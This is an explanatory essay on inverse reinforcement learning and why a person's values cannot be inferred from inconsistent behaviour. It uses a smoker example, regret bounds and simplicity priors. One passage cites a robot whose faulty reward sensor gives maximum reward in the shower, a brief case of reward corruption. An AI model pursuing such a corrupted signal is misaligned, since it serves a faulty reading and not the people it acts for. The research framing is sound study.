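# Inferring a person's values when their behaviour is inconsistent

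## How preferences are inferred from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a branch of machine learning, researchers try to work out what a person wants from what they do. They treat the person's actions as attempts to gain something, and search for values of the possible gains, expressed as numbers, that would explain the actions. Those numbers can guide a machine that acts for the person, or help predict what the person would do if circumstances changed.

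Inferring preferences from behaviour suits people who do what they want to do, but not someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses this example to warn that a model can predict the smoking very well and still fail to identify what the smoker values. If a learner sees only the smoking, the person could be someone who likes cigarettes better than going without, someone who dislikes the taste and dreads withdrawal, someone who has never heard that cigarettes do harm, or someone who resolves every morning to stop and gives in every afternoon. A machine that kept the house stocked with cigarettes would please some of these people but wrong the others.

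The problem of inferring preferences from behaviour is older than machine learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace it to control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function by observing an optimal controller. Economists took up a similar problem in the 1970s, trying to infer utility functions from choices. In machine learning, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make an observed behaviour optimal.

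### The inverse problem

The learner observes the behaviour of a person called the *demonstrator*. At each moment the demonstrator is in some situation, or *state*, s, and chooses an *action* a. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that this action leads to the next state s′. A *policy* π(a | s) describes the demonstrator's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in every state. For example, a person's policy might be to smoke whenever a craving comes, and one time in ten otherwise.

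A *reward function* R(s, a) represents the demonstrator's preferences by assigning a number to each action a in each state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. It multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 1/2, a reward of 8 two steps away counts as 2 today. The value of a course of action is the sum of its discounted rewards, and Q(s, a) denotes the expected value of taking action a in state s now and choosing as well as possible from then on.

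The last component is the *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into a policy, π = p(R). It covers everything about how the person's preferences lead to actions, including their foresight and mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024) call it a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A perfect optimiser has a different planner from someone who decides by flipping a coin, whatever the stakes.

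Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy π from a reward R. In the inverse problem, the learner is given the policy, or enough behaviour to estimate it, along with the transition rule, the discount factor and an assumed planner p. It must then find an R for which p(R) = π. The reward is *identifiable* if unlimited observation would determine it under those assumptions.

Ng and Russell assumed that people are flawless optimisers. Under that assumption, the rewards that fit a policy are exactly the solutions to a set of linear inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always solves them, because every action is optimal for a person who cares about nothing. Observing the person in other situations does not rule this reward out, since it fits whatever they do there too. The assumption also makes ordinary variation in behaviour hard to explain, because a flawless optimiser has no reason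 to smoke on Monday and abstain on Tuesday in the same circumstances unless the two options are equally good.

Most work therefore assumes a noisier demonstrator, who takes better actions with exponentially higher probability. Such a person is *Boltzmann-rational*:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β sets how sharply the person responds to differences in value. Suppose smoking has value 2 and abstaining has value 1. With β = 1 the probability of smoking is e² / (e² + e), or about 73%. With β = 3 it rises to 95%. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they become the flawless optimiser again.

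The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the strength of a preference from how often a person acts on it. If a learner sees someone smoke on 73% of occasions, it takes the log-odds, ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, as β times the difference in value between smoking and not smoking. This improves on the optimiser model because indifference no longer fits the behaviour, since an indifferent person would smoke half the time. But the formula works less well for a smoker who wishes to quit. If that person smokes on 99 days in 100, the log-odds are about 4.6, and the learner infers a very strong preference for smoking, because its only evidence of the wish to quit is the one day without a cigarette.

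### Four reasons why a person looks inconsistent

The Boltzmann formula treats every departure from the best action as random noise. Some departures are random, as when a smoker reaches for the packet during a phone call one day but not the next. Such slips have no consistent direction, so they average out with enough observations.

A *false belief* can change what a person does without changing what they want. Evans and colleagues describe a person looking for somewhere to eat when the noodle shop has closed, and the learner does not know whether the person is aware of this. Walking towards the shop is evidence of a taste for noodles if the person thinks it is open, but not if they know it is closed. Similarly, a smoker who thinks that light cigarettes are harmless is acting sensibly given that belief, and correcting it could change the behaviour.

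A *systematic bias* shifts behaviour in the same direction every time. In another of Evans and colleagues' examples, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and when she gets close to the doughnuts she goes in. She is time-inconsistent because she discounts hyperbolically, which gives near rewards extra weight. More data does not correct the error of a learner that allows only for noise. If Alice gives in on most evenings, the learner assigns a steadily higher probability to her preferring doughnuts.

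Finally, inconsistent behaviour may reflect a *real conflict* between wants. A smoker can know the risks, foresee the craving, plan for it competently, and still both want the cigarette and want to be someone who doesn't. This conflict doesn't need correcting the way a false belief does. A reward function gives each action one number, and it is far from obvious which of the smoker's wants should determine that number.

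A short stretch of behaviour may fit several of these causes. When Evans and colleagues showed people such journeys, the participants recognised the ambiguity and gave a range of explanations. The causes also combine. Someone may be torn about smoking, misinformed about the health risks, and absent-minded.

### What stays hidden when the planner is known

Even a learner that knows the demonstrator's planner exactly cannot fully determine the reward from behaviour. The next section covers the harder case, in which the learner must infer the planner and the reward together.

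Some of what behaviour leaves undetermined about a person's rewards makes little difference. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimiser behaves the same whether its rewards are counted in dollars or cents, and that a fixed bonus in every state changes no decision. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states are the same incentives on different scales. Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability and recommend ignoring it. For a Boltzmann-rational person the scale matters a little, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A learner that knows β can therefore determine the scale. If it has the wrong β, it infers rewards that are in the right proportions but on the wrong scale.

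*Potential shaping* is more troublesome. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced it as a way to speed up the training of artificial agents without changing what they end up doing. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the amount

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

The bonus for entering a state cancels the penalty for leaving it, so their total over a whole course of action depends only on the starting point, which the demonstrator cannot change. Every choice therefore keeps its advantage over the alternatives. Adding a constant to all rewards is the special case in which every state has the same potential.

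For example, suppose a smoker is always in one of two states, craving or calm. Each hour the person either smokes, which leaves them calm an hour later, or abstains, which leaves them craving. Here γ = 1/2, and reward A is 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining. Setting Φ(craving) = 0 and Φ(calm) = −4 then determines reward B.

| State now | Action | Next state | Reward A | Reward B | Q under A | Q under B |
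|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | Smoke | Calm | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Craving | Abstain | Craving | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm | Smoke | Calm | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Calm | Abstain | Craving | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Under both rewards, smoking is worth exactly 1 more than abstaining in either state, so a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 smokes 73% of the time. Hourly records of whether the person smoked therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, however many there are. Under the first reward, the person enjoys cigarettes, while under the second they find each cigarette a mild nuisance, at −1, and smoke because an hour of calm is worth 4.

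Cao and colleagues show exactly how many reward functions are consistent with an observed policy in the *maximum-entropy* model. This is a close relative of the Boltzmann model in which the demonstrator collects a small bonus for keeping their choices random and takes that bonus into account when planning. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k entries, but a policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state's value. The smoker's reward has four entries, and the policy fixes two. Of the two remaining unknowns, one is the harmless constant, and the other is how much better it is to be calm than to be craving.

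Whether the second unknown causes harm depends on how the learner uses the reward it infers. Skalse and Abate proved that, if the environment and discount factor stay the same, all rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy demonstrator rank all possible policies in the same order. A machine that takes over the smoker's choices in the same two-state world will therefore serve the person equally well whether it uses A or B.

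Change the world and the agreement ends. Give the smoker a nicotine patch that keeps them calm whether they smoke or not. Under reward A the pleasure of smoking is untouched, and the person still smokes 73% of the time. Under reward B smoking has become a nuisance with no purpose, and the rate drops to 27%. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the patch needs to know precisely the thing that the records leave out. (Ng, Harada and Russell did prove that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, but only if someone recalculates the bonus from the moves that actually occur. Once a learner has written the bonus down as a price on smoking and a price on calm, it has built the old environment's transitions into those prices.)

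Skalse and Abate show that even if the transition rule changes in only one state, some rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance permits. That measure is tied to how much value one loses by pursuing the wrong reward, so a small change in the world can do great damage. This happens because potentials can be arbitrarily large. If calm is worth 400 and a cigarette −199, the smoker again smokes 73% of the time, but a patch that works one time in a hundred is now enough to lower the rate to 27%. This is a worst case, and few people would take that reward function seriously as a description of anyone. But the behaviour alone can't rule it out, so doing that requires some prior view about what people are like.

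### Watching the person in more than one environment

The learner can solve the problem the patch created by observing the smoker both with and without the patch. With the patch on, smoking and abstaining lead to the same future, so the smoking rate depends only on the immediate worth of a cigarette compared with abstaining. If the rate stays at 73%, a cigarette is worth 1 more than abstaining. The records from before the patch then imply that calm is worth nothing extra, so reward A is the answer, up to a constant.

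Cao and colleagues prove in general that if the same reward governs a maximum-entropy demonstrator in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, the learner can recover it up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states exactly what "sufficiently different" means in terms of shaping: the learner cannot recover the reward only if some non-trivial potential in the first environment and some non-trivial potential in the second would alter it in the same way. The smoker's case illustrates the result for discount factors. Under reward B, a cigarette lowers reward now and brings calm later, so a less patient smoker with γ = 1/4 would smoke only half the time. Under reward A, patience does not affect how often the person smokes.

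Amin and Singh reached a similar conclusion earlier for flawless optimisers whose rewards depend only on the state. They call the ambiguity that further observation can remove *experimental* unidentifiability. A learner that can impose any transition rule can remove it completely with a small, logarithmic number of experiments. A learner restricted to a fixed set of environments can choose among them greedily and still gather nearly as much information as possible. Their examples are a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze and an engineer who asks a driver to cross different terrains. Changing the environment itself matters. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Amin, Jiang and Singh observe that if human and machine share only a single task, the ambiguity remains even when they act together and the human can act to reduce the machine's uncertainty.

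These results are quite reassuring for mice and drivers, but their conditions are hard to meet in people's lives. Nobody can change a smoker's environment at will or set their patience to a chosen value, though comparing two people with the same tastes and different patience would serve. The theorems also require the reward and the planner to stay the same while the environment changes. A smoker who moves to a town without tobacconists may meet fewer temptations, and if temptation distorts their choices, the learner will wrongly treat a change in the distortion as evidence about what they want.

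### The same problem in econometrics

Economists independently developed a method much like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures side by side. Dynamic discrete choice arose in the 1980s, more than a decade before IRL. It also infers rewards from sequences of choices, uses the same mathematical framework, and leads to the same exponential formula for choice probabilities.

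The two fields explain the randomness differently. In the economists' account, the person always takes the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. On the days when our smoker abstained, perhaps it was raining or a friend was visiting. In maximum-entropy IRL, the person directly prefers to vary their actions. Rawat and Rust note that an earlier Bayesian strand of IRL treats the variation as error. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' and maximum-entropy accounts, suitably scaled, imply identical behaviour, so no record of states and actions could favour either. Which account is right hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to help the smoker, because on the economists' account the days without a cigarette were not departures from the smoker's preferences.

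Economists encountered the identification problem too, and Rawat and Rust list proofs of it from 1993, 1994 and 2002 alongside the 1999 paper on shaping. They illustrate the problem with a method that fits anyone's behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each choice to the logarithm of its observed probability. For the smoker, this gives about −0.31 for smoking and −1.31 for abstaining, which is reward A minus a constant. The method always explains behaviour entirely by immediate payoffs, as though the person never looked ahead.

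Economists often deal with this problem by assuming that the reward of one "anchor" action is already known in every state. This can be reasonable. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, a reader who stops reading gets nothing further from the story, so zero is a natural value for stopping. For the smoker, setting the value of abstaining to zero in both states yields reward A, which implies that the patch will fail. But if reward B is correct, abstaining while calm is worth 4, and the forecast is wrong even though reward A fits the original data perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", which seems to understate the problem.

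Economists worry about which preferences explain a person's choices because they want to forecast the effects of policies that nobody has tried, such as a cut in Denmark's very high tax on new cars. Much research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has had an easier goal, which is to build a machine that performs well on tasks like those it has seen. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24%. For that purpose, it may not matter much whether drivers avoid hills because they dislike them or because hills slow them down.

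The usual methods in both fields assume that people plan well, and most also assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A method that drops the second assumption has to hold something else fixed. Rawat and Rust cite a study that recovered professional tennis players' beliefs about their own serves, which was possible because a server almost certainly wants to win the game. The smoker's reward is less clear. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work in either field on people who plan imperfectly, and little understanding of how to tell an inability to optimise from a mistaken belief.

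## Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

A learner can infer a preference of strength 1 from a smoking rate of 73% only if it assumes a planner, such as a Boltzmann-rational smoker with β = 1. We have no such formula for a real smoker, who may smoke as much from craving as from enjoyment. The learner then has to infer both the planner p and the reward R from the policy π, knowing only that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this equation places no restriction on R.

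### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann simplify the learner's task by assuming that it knows the environment and the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. The learner can therefore predict every action, so watching the person would teach it nothing more. They also assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that policies are deterministic, with one action for each state. Assuming deterministic policies loses very little generality because a state can contain the person's entire history.

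A planner here is any function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The policy need not score well under that reward function, or even depend on it, and the theorem relies mostly on this generality. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π, and the learner has to choose among the compatible pairs.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π for every reward function.

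That is the whole proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it trivial. They also consider fixing the planner and looking for a reward. Some reward will then fit as long as the planner can produce π at all. So a learner that sees someone smoke can rule out a planner that abstains under every reward, but it can't rule out any reward.

### Five accounts of one smoker

Many planners cause trouble besides the one in the proof, which seems contrived because nobody behaves the same way whatever they want. A minimal model of a smoker has one state (craving), two actions (smoke or abstain) and a policy of always smoking. A sensible account is that this person would rather abstain but smokes because of the craving. In this account, smoking is worth 0 and abstaining 1, but the planner adds 2 to smoking for the craving before choosing the action with the higher total. Smoking then scores 2 and abstaining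 1, so the person smokes. Four other accounts predict exactly the same behaviour.

| Account | Worth of smoking | Worth of abstaining | How the planner picks an action | Value lost by smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 0 | 1 | Adds 2 to smoking, then takes the larger | 1 |
| Sign-flipped | 0 | −1 | Reverses both signs, adds 2 to smoking, then takes the larger | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Smokes whatever the rewards are | 0 |
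| Greedy | 1 | 0 | Takes the larger immediate reward | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | Takes the smaller immediate reward | 1 |

The last three are *degenerate pairs*. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build them from any policy, however complicated. The indifferent pair combines the planner from the proof with a reward of zero everywhere. The greedy pair uses a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. A planner that maximises only the immediate reward then reproduces the policy, so every habit counts as a want. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner gives the anti-greedy pair, which describes a person who always does what they like least.

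Degenerate pairs are fairly easy to spot because they don't allow for an ordinary mixture of good and bad decisions. The person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every decision they make is a mistake under the anti-greedy pair.

The sign-flipped pair is harder to dismiss on those grounds. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward R as p would treat −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel. This works for every compatible pair, including the true one. If the true account of someone's life is detailed, with sensible choices in some places and lapses in others, the flipped account is equally detailed. In the smoker's case, the flipped account describes someone who is better off smoking, tries to abstain, and benefits from failing. This is absurd as psychology, but it predicts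 the smoker's behaviour perfectly. A machine that believed it would keep supplying cigarettes, while one that believed the reluctant account would help the person quit.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest account, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue does not work either.

### An agent with three buttons

The point holds even without absurd planners. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes an agent whose complete program fits in a few lines. The agent has two buttons, B0 and B1, and an outsider has a third, X. The agent presses B0 once per turn until someone presses X, then switches to B1. Another press of X switches it back. The agent shuts off after a fixed number of turns.

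Suppose an agent presses button B0 every turn until an outsider presses X, and presses B1 from then on. This behaviour fits three readings of what the agent wants. It may want to press B0, in which case X works like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press B1, in which case X frees it from a tiresome social obligation. Or it may want whichever button it is currently pressing, because X changes which of the two gives it pleasure. If the agent runs for ten turns and the outsider presses X after the sixth, the agent gets what it wants on 6 turns under the first reading, 4 under the second and all 10 under the third. An outsider who wished to help should never press X if the first reading is right and should press it at once if the second is right. Under the third, it makes no difference.

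Here the learner has the agent's entire program as well as its behaviour, and all three readings remain possible. One reader of the post objected that Armstrong had left out the biology. If pressing X lowered the agent's evolutionary fitness, the reader argued, that would show that X had damaged it. This would settle the case only if we assume that an agent wants whatever serves its reproduction. Armstrong and Mindermann reject that assumption for people, and people who use contraception presumably want things that don't serve their reproduction.

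### Why further observation does not help

When the learner knows how the agent plans, observing the agent in more environments can identify its reward function, except that no environment can rule out a reward of zero. Amin and Singh handle this exception by counting any answer as correct if the agent really is indifferent. If the learner instead allows for every possible planner, no environment can rule out any reward function.

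Suppose a person smokes without a nicotine patch and abstains with one. A learner that assumes competent planning will conclude that they smoked for the sake of calm. The same behaviour is also consistent with their having wanted to abstain all along, with the patch removing the craving that made them smoke. Or they may like smoking without a patch and like abstaining with one, which is the greedy account. Formally, a new environment only adds states. The policy becomes a longer list of actions, and there is still a planner that returns the whole list under every reward. Interviewing the smoker also lengthens the list, because saying "I wish I could quit" is another action in another situation.

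The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in 2015, before the theorem. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation, in any form, to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered this problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

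Christiano argues that a machine meant to make better decisions than a person must sometimes depart from that person's behaviour. If it acts on a perfectly accurate model of the smoker, it will choose to smoke whenever the smoker would. To identify which behaviour to disregard, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes, which he therefore calls "the main affair". Researchers normally choose between models by checking which predicts better, but that test doesn't work here because a bad model of mistakes predicts as well as a good one if it is paired with a suitable reward.

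Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people act nearly rationally and a simple model of their errors is enough. He doubts that such a model would be enough for designing a city or running a company. That is a judgement about difficulty, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann prove impossibility under a very permissive premise. If that premise turns out to be too permissive, I would give Christiano's argument more weight in practice.

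### What ignorance of the planner can cost

Suppose a machine must act for the person anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly it might do by its *regret*, the value lost by following a policy π instead of the best one:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R),

where V(π, R) is the total reward that π can expect to collect under R, and V\*(R) is the most that any policy can.

Suppose the machine must decide once whether to give the smoker a cigarette or withhold it. If it gives the cigarette, the worst case is a person for whom smoking is worth −1 and abstaining 1, and the regret is 2. If it withholds the cigarette, the worst case is a person with the opposite values, and the regret is also 2. A coin flip gives either person an expected value of 0 when they could have had 1, so the regret is 1. No other odds do better, because giving the cigarette with probability q leads to a regret of 2q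 for the first person and 2(1 − q) for the second, and the larger of these is always at least 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a general bound. For any policy the machine follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. The proof pairs each reward R with its negative, −R. A policy that earns 5 under R earns −5 under −R, so its two values cancel, and the best policy for −R is the worst for R. The policy's regrets under R and −R therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst policies for R, so at least one of them must be half that gap or more. With a single cigarette the gap is 2, so the bound is 1, which the coin flip achieves.

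Everitt and colleagues were thinking of a robot with a faulty reward sensor. In their example, a house robot finds that its sensor gives the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. Water may have shorted the sensor. But if every kind of fault is possible, the shower reading may be correct, and some other reward that the robot might pursue instead, such as the one for baking cakes, may be the faulty one and really be bad. Armstrong and Mindermann carry the result over by treating a person's behaviour as a possibly faulty reading of what they want. (Their introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", but the bound they state is half.)

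This is a worst case, in which a machine that has watched the smoker for years does no better than a coin flip. It would not necessarily do so badly with an actual smoker, since any view about which rewards are more likely would improve its odds.

### Does anyone allow every planner?

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem, without qualification, as showing that preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. The proof is sound, but "alone" excludes even the assumption that people's actions have something to do with their wants, and everyone who studies the problem keeps that assumption. Everitt and colleagues call their theorem unsurprising, since allowing every possible fault leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann concede the same about theirs.

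A reader of Armstrong's post argued that one everyday choice is enough to discard the anti-greedy, sign-flipped and zero-reward accounts. That morning he had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. Under the first two accounts he wanted to be stabbed, and under the third he didn't care. Armstrong replied that any particular reward is easy to rule out, but that a vast number of others remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them amounts to writing the right reward by hand. The reader answered that each test excludes large groups of rewards at once. Armstrong eventually agreed that a few obvious constraints exclude a great deal, but denied that they would leave only safe or reasonable rewards.

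Both have a point, but the smoker example suggests that Armstrong's argument is stronger. The sandwich is evidence of what the reader wants only if we assume that he did what he wanted on that occasion. The same assumption would imply that the smoker wants to smoke. To get both cases right, the learner would already need to know on which occasions people do what they want, which is what it was trying to find out.

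Another commenter suggested that the learner should assign a reward only if the person's behaviour does much better than random by that reward. In the table above, the reluctant smoker earns 0 by always smoking and would average 0.5 by flipping a coin, so the rule would reject the sensible account and keep the greedy one. The rule is more plausible when applied to a whole life, because the smoker presumably does well enough at work and at the shops. But then good decisions elsewhere can offset the reward lost by smoking, so the rule leaves open whether smoking is a mistake.

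Stronger assumptions about the demonstrator allow an observer to infer more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that the demonstrator is still learning how to act and is a *no-regret* learner, meaning roughly that the average loss from its choices shrinks towards zero over time. It finds that, in general, this assumption reveals only which action the demonstrator prefers in each state. That would be enough to tell whether our smoker prefers smoking, but the assumption fails for anyone who goes on smoking for forty years against their own wishes. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can also bound the error in its estimate of the reward. The paper notes, however, that a demonstrator who is still learning could be perfectly Boltzmann-rational only if it already knew exactly what each action is worth.

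Limiting the possible errors is not always enough either. Everitt and colleagues capped the number of situations that can give false reward readings and made the environment easy to move around in, but still constructed cases where an agent that reasons carefully about possible faults has nearly the worst possible regret. If ten situations can give false readings and rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent can lose 0.9 per step. Their agents observe rewards and ours observes behaviour, so the figure doesn't transfer, but the result is a reason not to assume that any reasonable-looking restriction will be enough.

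### Is this only the gap between is and ought?

Hume argued that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of this. One might object that the theorem only restates an old philosophical point in new notation.

The comparison is a little loose, because whether a smoker wants to quit seems to be a hidden fact about the smoker, not an ought. Calling the smoking a *mistake* introduces an ought, since it implies a standard that the smoker has failed to meet. Using the inferred reward as a machine's instructions introduces another. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to this second step in inverse reinforcement learning generally, arguing that the method treats descriptive facts about human behaviour as norms for what a machine should do. The paper adds that a learner that starts by assuming a person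 has a reward function can represent uncertainty about which one it is, but not about whether the person has one at all.

Even if the objection is right, it leaves the theorem standing, and the formal version shows where the missing premise has to go. To judge how strongly a policy supports a reward, the learner needs

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. Behaviour does not supply P(p), the probability that the learner gives each planner in advance. Suppose that the smoker either takes the better action or smokes compulsively, whatever they prefer. If the learner gives competence a probability of 0.9, smoking is certain for someone who prefers to smoke and has a probability of 0.1 for someone who prefers to abstain. The evidence favours a taste for smoking by 10 to 1. If the learner gives competence a probability of only 0.1, the odds fall to 10 to 9, and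 the same cigarettes tell it almost nothing. Since people do judge one another's wants every day, they must be getting their P(p) from somewhere.

### Would predicting behaviour be enough?

A learner could predict what people do without trying to infer their reward. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because all compatible pairs make the same predictions. Rawat and Rust point out that imitation learning, in which a machine copies a person's decisions directly, doesn't assume that those decisions are rational. Neither do economists' reduced-form models, which summarise behaviour without explaining it. If a tax has varied enough in the past, such a model can even forecast the effect of changing it.

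As Christiano's point about mimicry implies, predicting the smoker's next cigarette gives a machine no basis for discouraging it. Prediction also gets harder when circumstances change. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is given what the person would do in every situation, but a real learner has records from only some.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much can be inferred from records of behaviour. They study AI systems rather than people and make generous assumptions: the system always maximises its expected utility, observers can see that utility, and the system is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it is observed. The observers cannot see the system's internal model of what causes what.

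In the paper's main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the patients' blood pressure also affects the outcome. Observers want to predict which treatment it would choose for patients taking a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. The system could have either of two internal models, and both fit all the data equally well. In the first, the new patients have an 80% chance of a good outcome with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. In the second, they have a 40% chance with treatment 1 and 80% with treatment 0. The system would choose treatment 1 under the first model and treatment 0 under the second, and its past behaviour cannot show which model it has.

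Bellot and colleagues calculate from the records that the advantage the system assigns to treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without the records, it could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Watching the system in more environments can narrow the range further, and in some cases rule out a decision. Rawat and Rust cite similarly mixed findings about people from economics, where some forecasts about untried policies hold up even when the data leave people's preferences partly undetermined.

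These results weaken when the observers can't see the utility. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system whose own measure of health differs from the one the observers record. If the system's measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the recorded one does, the advantage of treatment 1 lies between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption connecting the two measures, the range returns to −1 to 1 and the observers can't predict anything about the new patients. Nobody records a smoker's utility either. To predict how the smoker would respond to something that no one like them has faced, such as a drug that abolishes craving, the learner would again have to assume something about how the smoker's behaviour relates to what they want.

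## Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When several theories fit all their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. A learner might choose among the accounts of the smoker in the same way, since they all predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this does not help, though Armstrong had at first thought it would.

### How simplicity rescues ordinary learning

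The *no-free-lunch* theorems of learning theory show that if every possible world is equally likely, no method of learning beats any other on average. Suppose a learner notes each day whether a person smokes, and treats all possible 31-day records as equally likely. After thirty days of smoking, only two records remain possible, one in which the person smokes on the last day and one in which they don't. The learner gives each a probability of 50%, so it has learned nothing about the last day from the first thirty.

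The usual solution is to give simpler hypotheses more weight. *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them. If the learner gives each hypothesis a probability proportional to 2 to the power −K, every extra bit halves the probability. "Smokes every day" takes a shorter program than "smokes for thirty days, then stops", which has to specify the number thirty. If that takes 7 more bits, then after thirty days of smoking the learner gives odds of 128 to 1 in favour of another cigarette.

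The learner may be wrong about this, but it will find out on the thirty-first day. Observing more behaviour cannot show whether it has chosen the right planner-reward pair, because every compatible pair will always predict the same behaviour. The learner therefore has to choose among them by simplicity alone.

### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann first note that, in every compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy π. Any program that outputs such a pair therefore becomes a program for π once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.

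The degenerate pairs are also hardly more complex than π, because each adds only a few short instructions to it, such as "ignore the reward". In symbols,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) − c₁ for every compatible pair, and

K(p, R) ≤ K(π) + c₂ for the three degenerate pairs,

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on the person. If π takes a billion bits and each constant is 100 bits, the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the simplest pair there is.

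A similar argument applies to the sign-flipped pair. We can turn the shortest program for the sensible account of the smoker into a program for its negative by adding an instruction to reverse the signs of both planner and reward, which lengthens the program by at most a small constant. Reversing the signs again restores the original, so the sensible account is also at most that much longer than its negative.

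All this depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the sensible pair while every other pair needed a very long description. A pair's complexity in one language differs from its complexity in another by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Deciding which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

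Armstrong and Mindermann ask that a language have short programs for six operations:

- attaching a zero reward to a planner;
- attaching the greedy planner to a reward;
- applying a planner to a reward;
- reversing the signs of both;
- turning a policy into the planner that always returns it;
- turning a policy into the reward for following it.

They call a language *c-reasonable* if converting any pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its negative, never adds more than c bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, since finding the largest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

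Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how small c has to be. A reviewer of their submitted draft complained that the corresponding constant could be large, and that the number of pairs as simple as the degenerate ones would then be exponentially larger still. The reviewer asked for an upper bound. The published paper rebuilds the argument around c-reasonable languages but does not give one.

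The size of the constant matters because each extra bit halves the probability a learner assigns to a pair. If the sensible pair were the simplest and the indifferent pair were 20 bits longer, the learner would assign the sensible pair about a million times the probability. So the proof that the degenerate pairs are *nearly* the simplest does not show that a learner would choose them. It would choose them only if the sensible pair were longer.

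The two extra minus signs in the sign-flipped account probably don't give us a reason to reject it, because neither account is the original from which the other derives. An engineer can write a program that maximises gains or one that minimises losses, and neither is inherently longer. On a machine that interprets its sign bit the other way round, the electrical activity that computes the first program computes the second. Any small difference in length would come from the conventions of the language and have nothing to do with the smoker.

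### The conjecture about the sensible pair

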